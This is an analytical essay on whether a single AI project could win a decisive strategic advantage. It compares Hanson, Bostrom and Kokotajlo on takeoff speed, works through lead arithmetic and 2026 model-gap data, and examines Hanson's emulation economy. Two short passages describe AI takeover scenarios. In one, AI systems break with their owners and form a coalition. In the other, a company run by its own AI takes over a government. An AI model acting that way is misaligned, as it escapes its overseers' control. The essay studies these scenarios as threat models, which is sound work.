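In November 2014 Hanson added a note to his post on Bostrom's book, clarifying his complaint. He praised its analysis of the consequences of a local explosion, but found no argument for expecting one, only a few factors that would make it more or less likely.

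This is a fair description of chapter 5, which works out what follows if the takeoff is fast. Bostrom gives his reasons for expecting a fast or medium takeoff in chapter 4. He treats a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and argues that the effort will jump once the system can contribute. This argument is about speed, and it gives no reason why one project's effort should exceed everyone else's, which was the step Hanson had asked about.

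Miles Brundage reached a similar verdict in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (*Futures*, 2015). He admired the book and thought it had shown that nobody could reasonably ignore the risks any longer, but he wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could rapidly outstrip all the others.

Brundage also cited two people whose doubts differed from Hanson's. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, which casts doubt on a formula with effort in the numerator. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block further progress in AI. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

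If Bengio's wall stood a little above human ability, the leader would stall there, and even a lead of several years would not stop a rival from catching up. Brundage thought that resolving such disagreements would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and he warned that the field might not be able to produce one.

### What a lead is worth

The same lead can be worth almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how fast the projects are growing. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second a time *L* behind, and that each doubles its capability in a time *D*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

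2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

If capability doubles every fifteen years, as the world economy roughly does, a project with a six-month lead is about 2 percent more capable than its nearest rival. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, which makes the project about 8,000 times as capable.

A project can be far ahead of the runner-up and still be smaller than all its rivals combined. If ten equal rivals are all six months behind the leader, and projects double in size every six months, the leader is twice as large as any one of them but only a fifth as large as all ten combined. To match the whole world, a company of OpenAI's size needs about ten and a half more doublings than the others. If the rest of the world goes through the same growth later, the company's lead has to be about ten and a half times *D*, which is the figure in the last column below.

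| Doubling time | Advantage over the runner-up from a six-month lead | Lead needed to match the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 times | about 160 years |
| 6 months | 2 times | 5.3 years |
| 2 weeks | 8,192 times | 21 weeks |

The lead of months to years that Bostrom considers typical is therefore enough if doubling takes weeks, but far too short if it takes years. The figure of 8,192 is close to the 10,000-fold jump that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need.

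These sums assume that the doubling time stays constant. In Forethought's model of accelerating growth, even a small initial difference can become enormous. With the constant *k* set to 1, the model is

*dY*/*dt* = *Y*<sup>2</sup>

Let the leader start at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
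| 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The leader's size goes to infinity at time 0.833, just after the last row. By then the follower has only reached 6, though it has stayed exactly one sixth of a time unit behind throughout. A lead can therefore stay the same length in time while the difference in power grows without limit.

Bostrom gives an example of this kind, measured in months. Outside effort at first doubles a system's ability every eighteen months. From the crossover onwards, the system's own effort also contributes, and its ability grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months. By the same equation, a rival six months behind would at that point have improved less than fourfold since its own crossover, and a rival one month behind about 25-fold. Bostrom notes that physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite, if nothing else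 did.

The equation also leaves out any exchange between the projects, and adding it can reverse the result. Suppose ten followers of size 1.0 compete with a leader of size 1.2. If the followers share nothing, each has reached 6 when the leader runs away, so the leader becomes larger than all ten combined, and adding more isolated followers would not change this. If they pool everything into a single project of size 10, they run away at a time of 0.1, when the leader has only reached 1.36.

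### Could a country keep its lead?

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, which is the share Forethought thinks a winner needs. It is harder to explain how they could pull ahead of economies they depend on.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading overnight, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought doubts that this dependence on trade would stop a country determined to dominate. It imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months. A gradual separation would do less damage.

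Diffusion is a much bigger obstacle. A country that led in AI would have plenty of mental work to sell, but most of the world's factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. If the US led, for example, American AI companies would compete to tell German factories how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, and would build the next generation there too. Forethought expects that, by default, most of the new physical technology would end up outside the leading country.

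Forethought suggests two ways a leading country might come to forbid such sales. A small group that had seized power in the United States might want to outgrow the rest of the world and could use obedient AI systems to enforce its bans. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. In both cases, the winner would be a state or bloc acting deliberately.

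Forethought also describes how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead could claim most of the rest and keep it after others caught up in technology. But if each country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, their shares would not change. Space may therefore affect how long dominance lasts, but it does little to shorten the lead a project needs to become dominant.

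### Selling or hoarding

A lead also depends on whether its owner sells new inventions or hoards them. In her notes on chapter 5, Grace doubted that this would be much of a strategic decision. She expected one choice to be obviously better when the time came, although nobody could yet tell which.

Grace's example was a lone inventor of writing. Writing helps people learn and invent, so it might have looked like a good basis for a private bid for power, but she thought the inventor should probably not have hoarded it. A script that only one person can read is useful for little more than keeping a diary, and its inventor gains far more once other people write down what they know.

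AI depends less on being shared, since a machine that does research is useful to its owner even if nobody else has one. AI companies also sell their models' answers over the internet while keeping the models and the methods behind them on their own computers. This weakens Hanson's argument that a project must choose between keeping its improvements to itself and earning money from them.

The arrangement can still leak information because, as Forethought points out, customers can train their own models on the answers they buy. Even an announcement can reveal a lot. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Forethought thinks this alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon had its own reasoning model, R1.

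Selling AI also divides up the power it brings, so a widely used AI, like a widely used operating system, need not be a single strategic actor. Grace pointed out that copies of one program can serve many owners, and that a company might adapt the copies to each customer's goals. The company's AI would then in a sense have taken over the world, but on behalf of much of society.

This answer assumes that customers really control their copies. In the discussion under his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems that decide to break with their owners and form a coalition. If all the copies had the same unwanted goals, they might form such a coalition more easily, and it would not matter much whose accounts they were running on.

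### A slow takeoff with one winner

Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, with progress spread over many projects. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that forecast for the sake of argument and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

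Kokotajlo started with military history and borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points above another wins about nine games in ten. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when steamships had iron hulls. He concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. If history runs ten to a hundred times faster, the required lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

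The Gulf War of 1991 supports part of this. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, recounts that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years lost 292 people and destroyed that army in a hundred-hour ground war.

But winning battles is easier than ruling the losers. One of Kokotajlo's readers mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States had a lead of about that size in 2001 and still failed politically. The same reader doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because Europe did not then produce enough fuel and steel to keep German tanks moving.

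A short lead is clearly worth more when the technology arrives in one large step. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the history of the bomb, treats America's four-year lead as a decisive advantage because the technology arrived so suddenly. A four-year lead in shipbuilding would not have counted for much. Other people doubt that even the bomb was decisive.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could get years ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations therefore has the most ideas available, even if the others together discover far more. It also progresses slightly faster than the others, so its stock of private innovations grows faster than theirs. This was a substantive answer to Hanson, whose second premise requires the leader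 to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

A project that hoards its innovations might lose them through leaks, spying, or products that others can copy. Kokotajlo argued that people and institutions would not leak ten times faster just because AI research had sped up tenfold. He also thought a project could live on investors' money for about five years, as Google's DeepMind had done while losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought it would be much easier to keep secrets within one AI project than within a whole economy like Britain's, where laws had failed to keep industrial methods in the country.

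He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive as progress accelerates. The first of them has a one-year lead, which leaks and sales reduce to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own estimate of a 10- to 100-fold speed-up gives only 5 to 50 years. By that calculation, the lead would reach the 30 years he considered sufficient only if the speed-up were at least sixtyfold.

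The funding is probably the weakest part of this story. Readers objected that in an economy growing so fast, companies that sold their technology would soon have far more to spend than last year's investors. OpenAI gets a large part of its money from customers, which supports their objection.

### The mistake about time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found an error his critics had all missed and withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time.

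Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks. Nobody managed to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century, and Kokotajlo thought that getting 3,000 ideas ahead would be nearly as hard.

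He compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table above shows the same situation, with the follower always one sixth of a time unit behind. If nine tenths of each project's progress comes from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car takes less and less time to cover it.

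So a lead shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up, unless the leader is producing most of the speed-up. This supports Hanson's side. The acceleration that METR measured inside Anthropic in 2026 would lengthen Anthropic's lead if it stayed within the company, but would shorten it if most of the new methods soon became available to everyone.

One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, a short lead in time could be enough, provided the project made enough discoveries during it. For example, if fifty secret inventions were enough to win a war, the side that had them would win even if its rival would have developed them all a few months later.

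Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates. Their remaining disagreement was about companies. Kokotajlo pictured a company gradually taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, not going to war with it. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems would already be running it.

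### How large are the leads in 2026?

The leading companies' public models are close in capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 on its capabilities index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2. The uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them. According to Epoch AI's trend line, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap represents less than three months of progress.

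Which model ranks first depends on the test. In November 2026, the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had also led that index in June. Five months is a respectable time to stay in first place, but no developer has come close to leaving the others far behind.

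China is further behind. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) reports near parity, based on a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford University's AI Index. The two findings are compatible because a few percent can take months to make up when the best models score close together.

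The most direct measure of diffusion is when an ability appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far these models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another estimate from the British government's AI institute.

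| Models behind | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber ability | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight behind closed, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
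| Open-weight behind closed, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These leads are similar to the shorter ones in Bostrom's table and much shorter than the longer ones, which are four or five years. They are less exact than they look because companies release models in steps, so an analyst has to round the gap up, round it down or fit a smooth line through the releases, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

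The average of four months in the table corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points.

Catching up with an old model is different from catching up with the current best. yaroslavvb calculated that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 in June, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by then, and the calculation doesn't show how long an open model would need to reach that score.

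Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on seventeen tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

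A follower several months behind can still do a lot of damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would have to defend itself against many rivals that had tools like this.

By the arithmetic above, a company of OpenAI's size with a seven-month lead could match the rest of the world only if it doubled about every three weeks. With a three-month lead, it would have to double every eight or nine days. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every fourteen weeks, and at that pace a company would grow by a factor of about four and a half in seven months. That is a large commercial advantage but far from a decisive strategic one, unless growth accelerates sharply during the lead.

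All these measurements cover models that outsiders can test. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would be hoarding for safety rather than conquest, but it could affect rivals in much the same way.

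Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore probably further ahead of everyone else than public data show. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its released one, a Chinese laboratory that trails the released model by seven months is thirteen months behind, unless it also has an unreleased model. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may be no larger than it looks, since both have unreleased models, but no public test can show which is ahead.

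## What is the emulation economy, and why would power in it be divided?

Hanson has argued against a single winner and has also described in detail a world without one. In most of this work, he assumes that the first machines as capable as people are brain emulations rather than ordinary software. Copies of human minds then do nearly all the work, and many competing firms, cities and families of copies hold power.

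### How to copy a person

An emulation would require three technologies. A scanner must record a particular brain in enough detail to show the type and position of every part of every nerve cell. Researchers need a model of how each type of part responds to the signals it receives, including what signals it sends out. And a computer must be fast enough to run all those models at once, connected as the scan shows. If all three are good enough, the emulation responds to the world as the original person would.

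Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to moving an old program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. ("Upload" was then the usual word for an emulation.) He expected designing intelligence from scratch to be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so he thought copying brains might come first.

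Hanson can apply what economists already know about wages, firms and cities because an emulation is still a person who wants things, bargains over pay and trusts some colleagues more than others. The big difference from human workers is that an employer can copy a trained emulation like a file.

The 1994 essay set out the basic idea. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a mathematical model of how such machines would affect growth and wages. Ten years later he wrote a popular version for engineers, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum. The fullest account is *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which covers topics from cooling pipes to religion. Hanson gives the forecast in the book less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

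### Why wages would fall

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can also borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. Even if most lawyers refuse, a few who accept can keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest one they will work for.

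Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn 100 dollars an hour each, and clients spend the same total on contracts whatever the price. Suppose also that an emulated lawyer costs 5 dollars per hour of work to run, including payments on the loan.

| Stage | Lawyers at work | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1,000 | $100 |
| Copying under way | 4,000 | $25 |
| Wage reaches the cost of a copy | 20,000 | $5 |
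| Hardware halves in price | 40,000 | $2.50 |

Clients get twenty times as much legal work for their money, even before hardware gets cheaper. A human lawyer who needs 20 dollars an hour to live on has to leave the profession, even though it employs more lawyers than ever. A large fraction of those lawyers are emulations of the same woman.

Hanson expects wages to stop falling a little above this level. He thinks that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to no more than four times the cost of the hardware, or 20 dollars in the example. Wages would soon fall even in professions without a trained emulation, since copies could borrow money to learn the work.

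A review on Econlib calls this Malthusian model the "eye of the storm" in Hanson's book. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. The prediction failed in the industrial world, where output grew faster than population. Emulations could push wages back down to subsistence, because their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers. Total wealth would still rise, and people who owned land or shares could live on the income from them.

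### Why growth would speed up

At present, a rich economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so the supply of workers holds growth back. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models what happens when that limit disappears. As long as people do the work, output grows each year at a rate

*g* = (*a* + *αn* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *n* is the growth of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how strongly output depends on labour, on ordinary capital such as factories, and on computers. Once computers can do the workers' jobs, the weight on labour moves to computers:

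*g* = (*a* + (*α* + *γ*)*p*) / (1 − *β* − *α* − *γ*)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. Technology grows by 1 percent a year and the population by 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 35 percent. The weights are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers.

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
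| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise by nearly 3% a year | halve every two years |
| Number of workers | grows by 1.5% a year | doubles in under 11 months |

The weight on labour now multiplies a 35 percent fall in price instead of 1.5 percent population growth. The denominator also shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, because extra output can now pay for extra workers, who produce more output.

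The result is sensitive to the weights. If Hanson raises all three by a fifth, output doubles in under six months, since the denominator is then close to zero. If some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because rich people like human servants, growth is slower. Giving such jobs a weight of 0.05 lengthens the doubling time from 18 to 27 months.

Hanson's later estimates of the economy's doubling time are much shorter and rest on different evidence. In IEEE Spectrum, he used earlier jumps in growth to estimate a doubling time of a week to a month. In *The Age of Em*, he expects the economy to double every few weeks, based on those jumps and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass.

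Forethought's estimate that physical capital would take about a year to double seems easier to defend than a few weeks, because the factories that make advanced chips now take years to build. A reader of Econlib (2016), however, found monthly doubling reasonable because an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

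Hanson's main estimates for the era are these:

| Feature | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Doubling time of the economy | a month or less |
| Typical speed of an emulation | about 1,000 times human speed |
| Clans that earn most of the wages | about 1,000 |
| Length of the era | a year or two |

A clan is all the emulations copied from one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's clans as having billions or even trillions of members each. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

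The speed is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction, according to *Variations*, a late chapter of the book. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of work, as the emulation experiences it, costs about the same whether it takes an hour of real time or 3.6 seconds. At 1,000 times human speed, the year or two the era lasts would feel like one or two thousand years to the emulations.

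Most emulations would be short-lived. Hanson expects most work to fall to "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when it is over. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn is lost. Longer-lasting emulations would mostly have a subjective age of 50 or more, when he thinks their productivity peaks.

### Why many parties would hold power

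Hanson expects divided power partly because there would be many clans. If 1,000 clans had equal shares, each would have to double about ten times to match all the others combined. Different jobs also favour different people, so a clan has to trade with other clans. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a large family of copies may lack the variety of thought that creative trades need, and in the book he expects firms to build teams from people who think differently.

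Geography divides the emulations further. Hanson puts most of them in a few big, dense city-states, because people who think fast have to be close together to talk without noticeable delays. Suppose an emulation reacts in a tenth of a second of its own time. At 1,000 times human speed, light travels only 30 kilometres in that time, so two emulations must be within 15 kilometres of each other for a signal to get there and back. At that speed, a ten-hour flight would feel like more than a year.

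This explains why cities form better than it explains why they stay independent. A signal takes a little over two subjective minutes to travel to the far side of the world and back, which is too slow for conversation but not necessarily too slow for governing the world. Slow physical transport is a more serious obstacle to conquest.

Trade would also spread the technology. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky considered a project that has just made emulations cheaper than the workers they would replace. Hanson expected the project to start selling them, even if this made leaks more likely, because the revenue would be so large.

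A central authority might try to prevent this by banning emulations or limiting copies. Hanson thinks worldwide limits would need very intrusive surveillance. Without a world government or a strong treaty, a country that refused emulations would only delay them until another country accepted them.

Carl Shulman doubted that governments would knowingly let private companies develop a technology that would leave humans a tiny, unemployable minority and upset every balance of power. He thought they would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and nations would adopt emulations, like other technologies, because they lower costs. Shulman's objection seems stronger on this point. Governments already restrict the sale of advanced chips, which also lower costs, and they would have much more reason to restrict emulations.

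Hanson also expects several changes that would tend to concentrate power. He thinks firms would be larger than today's and hold bigger shares of their markets. Strong central rulers would be more feasible, because a ruler could think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of himself. The leading clans would gradually take a larger share of jobs and capital. Hanson still expects shifting coalitions of clans to run most firms and cities, which assumes that the members of a clan mostly act together.

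The bigger problem is that the book does not explain how power came to be divided. It usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In a 2015 research proposal, included in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson described the book as analyzing a world where many independent actors have influence. He also wrote that he had concentrated on what happens after the transition because the transition is especially hard to forecast. But the transition is when a single winner would be most likely to emerge. *The Age of Em* therefore shows that a world of many powers is coherent and worth studying, but gives much less reason to think that emulations would lead to such a world.

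### An emulation that almost works

Hanson has always treated emulations as an exception to his doubts about sudden gains. A translation program that gets nine sentences in ten right is useful enough to sell while its makers improve it, but a brain model with one important fault, perhaps in how hormones affect mood, might produce only madness.

In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky described emulation technology improving all over the world until it crosses "a very sharp threshold" and suddenly produces working minds. Hanson answered, "Exactly," in an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*.

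A sudden change can still be widespread. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks how widespread it is depends on which of the three technologies arrives last. If it is cheaper computers, people can see the change coming and many can take part. If it is scanning, people still expect the change, but fewer take part. If it is a good model of brain cells, the change is narrow and unexpected, since one laboratory may find the model when the scans and computers are already available.

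Shulman described how a single project could exploit such a moment. Once an emulation costs less than an engineer's salary, the project can copy its own engineers and set them to work on improving emulations. He let *s* stand for the knowledge the project has built up, *h* for its computing hardware, and *e* for the number of researchers it can run on each unit of hardware. Knowledge then grows at the rate

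*ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*

and *e* rises with *s*, because better knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. Shulman pointed out that a government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, enough for many millions of copies.

Hanson's own growth figures strengthen this case. A company with OpenAI's present share of the world economy would need about ten and a half unmatched doublings to equal the rest of the world. At one doubling a month, it would get there by keeping emulations to itself for less than eleven months. Many of the leads in Bostrom's table of earlier technologies were longer. So if Hanson is right about the speed, his divided world depends heavily on the first project selling or leaking its emulations early. If doubling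 takes a year, the project needs a lead of more than ten years, and Hanson's conclusion is much more likely to hold.

Hanson has never denied that the first uploads would have an advantage. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. He also argued that delay would make things worse, because with cheaper computers the early uploads could multiply and gain experience even faster. These early winners would be copies of a few dozen people rather than one agent, but that is far fewer than 1,000.

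### Would emulations remain human?

Hanson can apply ordinary economics only if emulations keep behaving like people. He assumes their minds can be adjusted in limited ways but not redesigned, because brains are too complex and too poorly understood. Emulations might lose some of their interest in art, sex or raising children, or have particular brain regions enlarged. He expects the habits that support social life to last longest.

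Yudkowsky thought Hanson had undermined this argument himself. In 2008, Hanson had predicted that engineers would make emulations cheaper by several factors of ten, by trying shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make a mind a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy far more detail than it needed, and that the savings would come from leaving out the unneeded detail.

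Removing useless detail from an emulated brain is easier than redesigning a mind. But the engineers who did it would learn a good deal about which parts of a brain matter. They could also test every change on as many copies as they liked, at a thousand times human speed, so human nature might not survive for long after that.

Selection alone could make emulations strange, even if nobody altered their brains. Investors would choose people to emulate who worked hard, cooperated and accepted a bare living, and would then copy the ones who did best. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the result might be trillions of copies of "a few very docile human minds". His colleague Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib that emulations selected this way would differ little from other AI. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan said he could have set aside his disbelief in the technology if the reasoning from it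 had been rigorous, but he thought it wasn't.

### Other AI came first

Hanson's premise was that emulations would arrive long before AI that programmers build in the usual ways. In a talk, *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their own field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total.

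J. Storrs Hall, whose comment appears on Muehlhauser's page, agreed with Hanson that no single AI would undergo an intelligence explosion but thought this premise very shaky. Events have supported Hall, because language models already do much of the work Hanson wanted emulations for, including a growing share of AI research.

Hanson had answered a milder version of the objection, that other AI would follow emulations within hours and leave no era worth studying. In *Researcher returns diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, he supposed that emulations arrived halfway through twenty economic doublings. The remaining ten would then take ten months, or at least ten centuries of subjective time. His critics replied that a million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second.

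Hanson pointed out that such a team would cost as much as a trillion human-speed workers. An economy with the labour of eight billion people would need to double seven times before it could afford the team, even if it did nothing else. He also cited evidence that progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. This evidence is a weaker answer than the cost of the team, and it helps him less than he suggests. The critics had multiplied research effort by a hundred billion, and the square root of that is still more than 300,000, which would shrink three centuries to about eight hours.

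Neither answer applies if other AI comes first. Hanson's emulations are in demand because nothing else can do their jobs, and he assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations appeared. If machines already do most of the work, emulations have to compete with them from the start.

Brain research has advanced but is still a long way from emulating a human brain. The project Hanson praised in 2008 had modelled about 10,000 rat neurons. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

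A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what each cell does. Biologists mapped nearly all the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and in 2025 they were still trying to build a model that reproduces its behaviour. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules and is therefore infeasible.

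Computers are closer to being ready. In 1994 Hanson assumed that an emulation would need 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. One leading AI chip now performs about that many simple operations a second, though supplying the memory would take hundreds of chips. If his assumption is roughly right, computers will not be the last of the three technologies to arrive. The transition would then be narrow, and if cell models arrive last it would also surprise people, so it would favour a single project more than the world he described would.

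The arguments about wages and growth also apply to AI that isn't emulated from human brains. The 1998 model covers any machine that can replace a worker, and a company can copy a trained AI model just as it could copy the contract lawyer. But the division into 1,000 clans depends on emulation, because it comes from the number of different people worth copying. A handful of companies make today's leading AI models, so there are far fewer originals to copy.

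### AI as ordinary software

Hanson planned to study a second multipolar scenario, in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of software tools. AI Impacts held an afternoon workshop with him in Berkeley on 26 January 2015 to find research projects on multipolar scenarios. Grace announced the workshop in *Event* (2015).

AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* records projects that people suggested. One is to assume that AI resembles other software and study how far ahead leading software teams usually are and how often the lead changes hands. Another is to investigate whether a team that created emulations years before anyone else would have extreme influence and keep it.

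In May 2015, Hanson proposed a three-year study of AI as ordinary software to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. He planned to spend the first year collecting models of software costs and programmer productivity, the second applying them to AI near human level, and the third preparing the results for a wider audience. He expected the transition to this kind of AI to be easier to forecast than the transition to emulations, because software is worth a lot of money well before it matches a person. The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI show that he was right about software's value.

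Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded the work in June 2016. According to its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), the grant came to $277,435 over three years, including $12,910 added in July 2017 to cover the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching. The organisation did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely. Its main concern was that the scenario might prove to have been "foreseeably very unlikely", for instance because advanced AI was very different from other software.

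That concern was partly justified, since developers do not build today's models out of separate tools. But several companies compete to sell these models and none dominates, which is the part of the scenario that matters most to whether there will be a single winner.

Open Philanthropy hoped for a book, but Hanson did not publish one on the subject during the three years. His next book, *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives in everyday life. The closest published result is a 2020 paper by Keller Scholl and Hanson, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, which used expert ratings of how automated 832 American job types were between 1999 and 2019. The features that made a job easy to automate hardly changed over that period, and Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a revolution. This supports Hanson's picture of gradual accumulation, but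 the ratings stop just before language models became useful at work.

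## Would power stay divided, or would one winner emerge later?

Even if many parties share power when machines first match people, as Hanson expects, one of them might still win later. At the end of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that several powers could remain after machine intelligence arrives, and describes three ways they might later become a singleton: another technological jump, the growth of huge organisations whose members all want the same thing, or a treaty. Any of these would continue a long trend towards larger political units.

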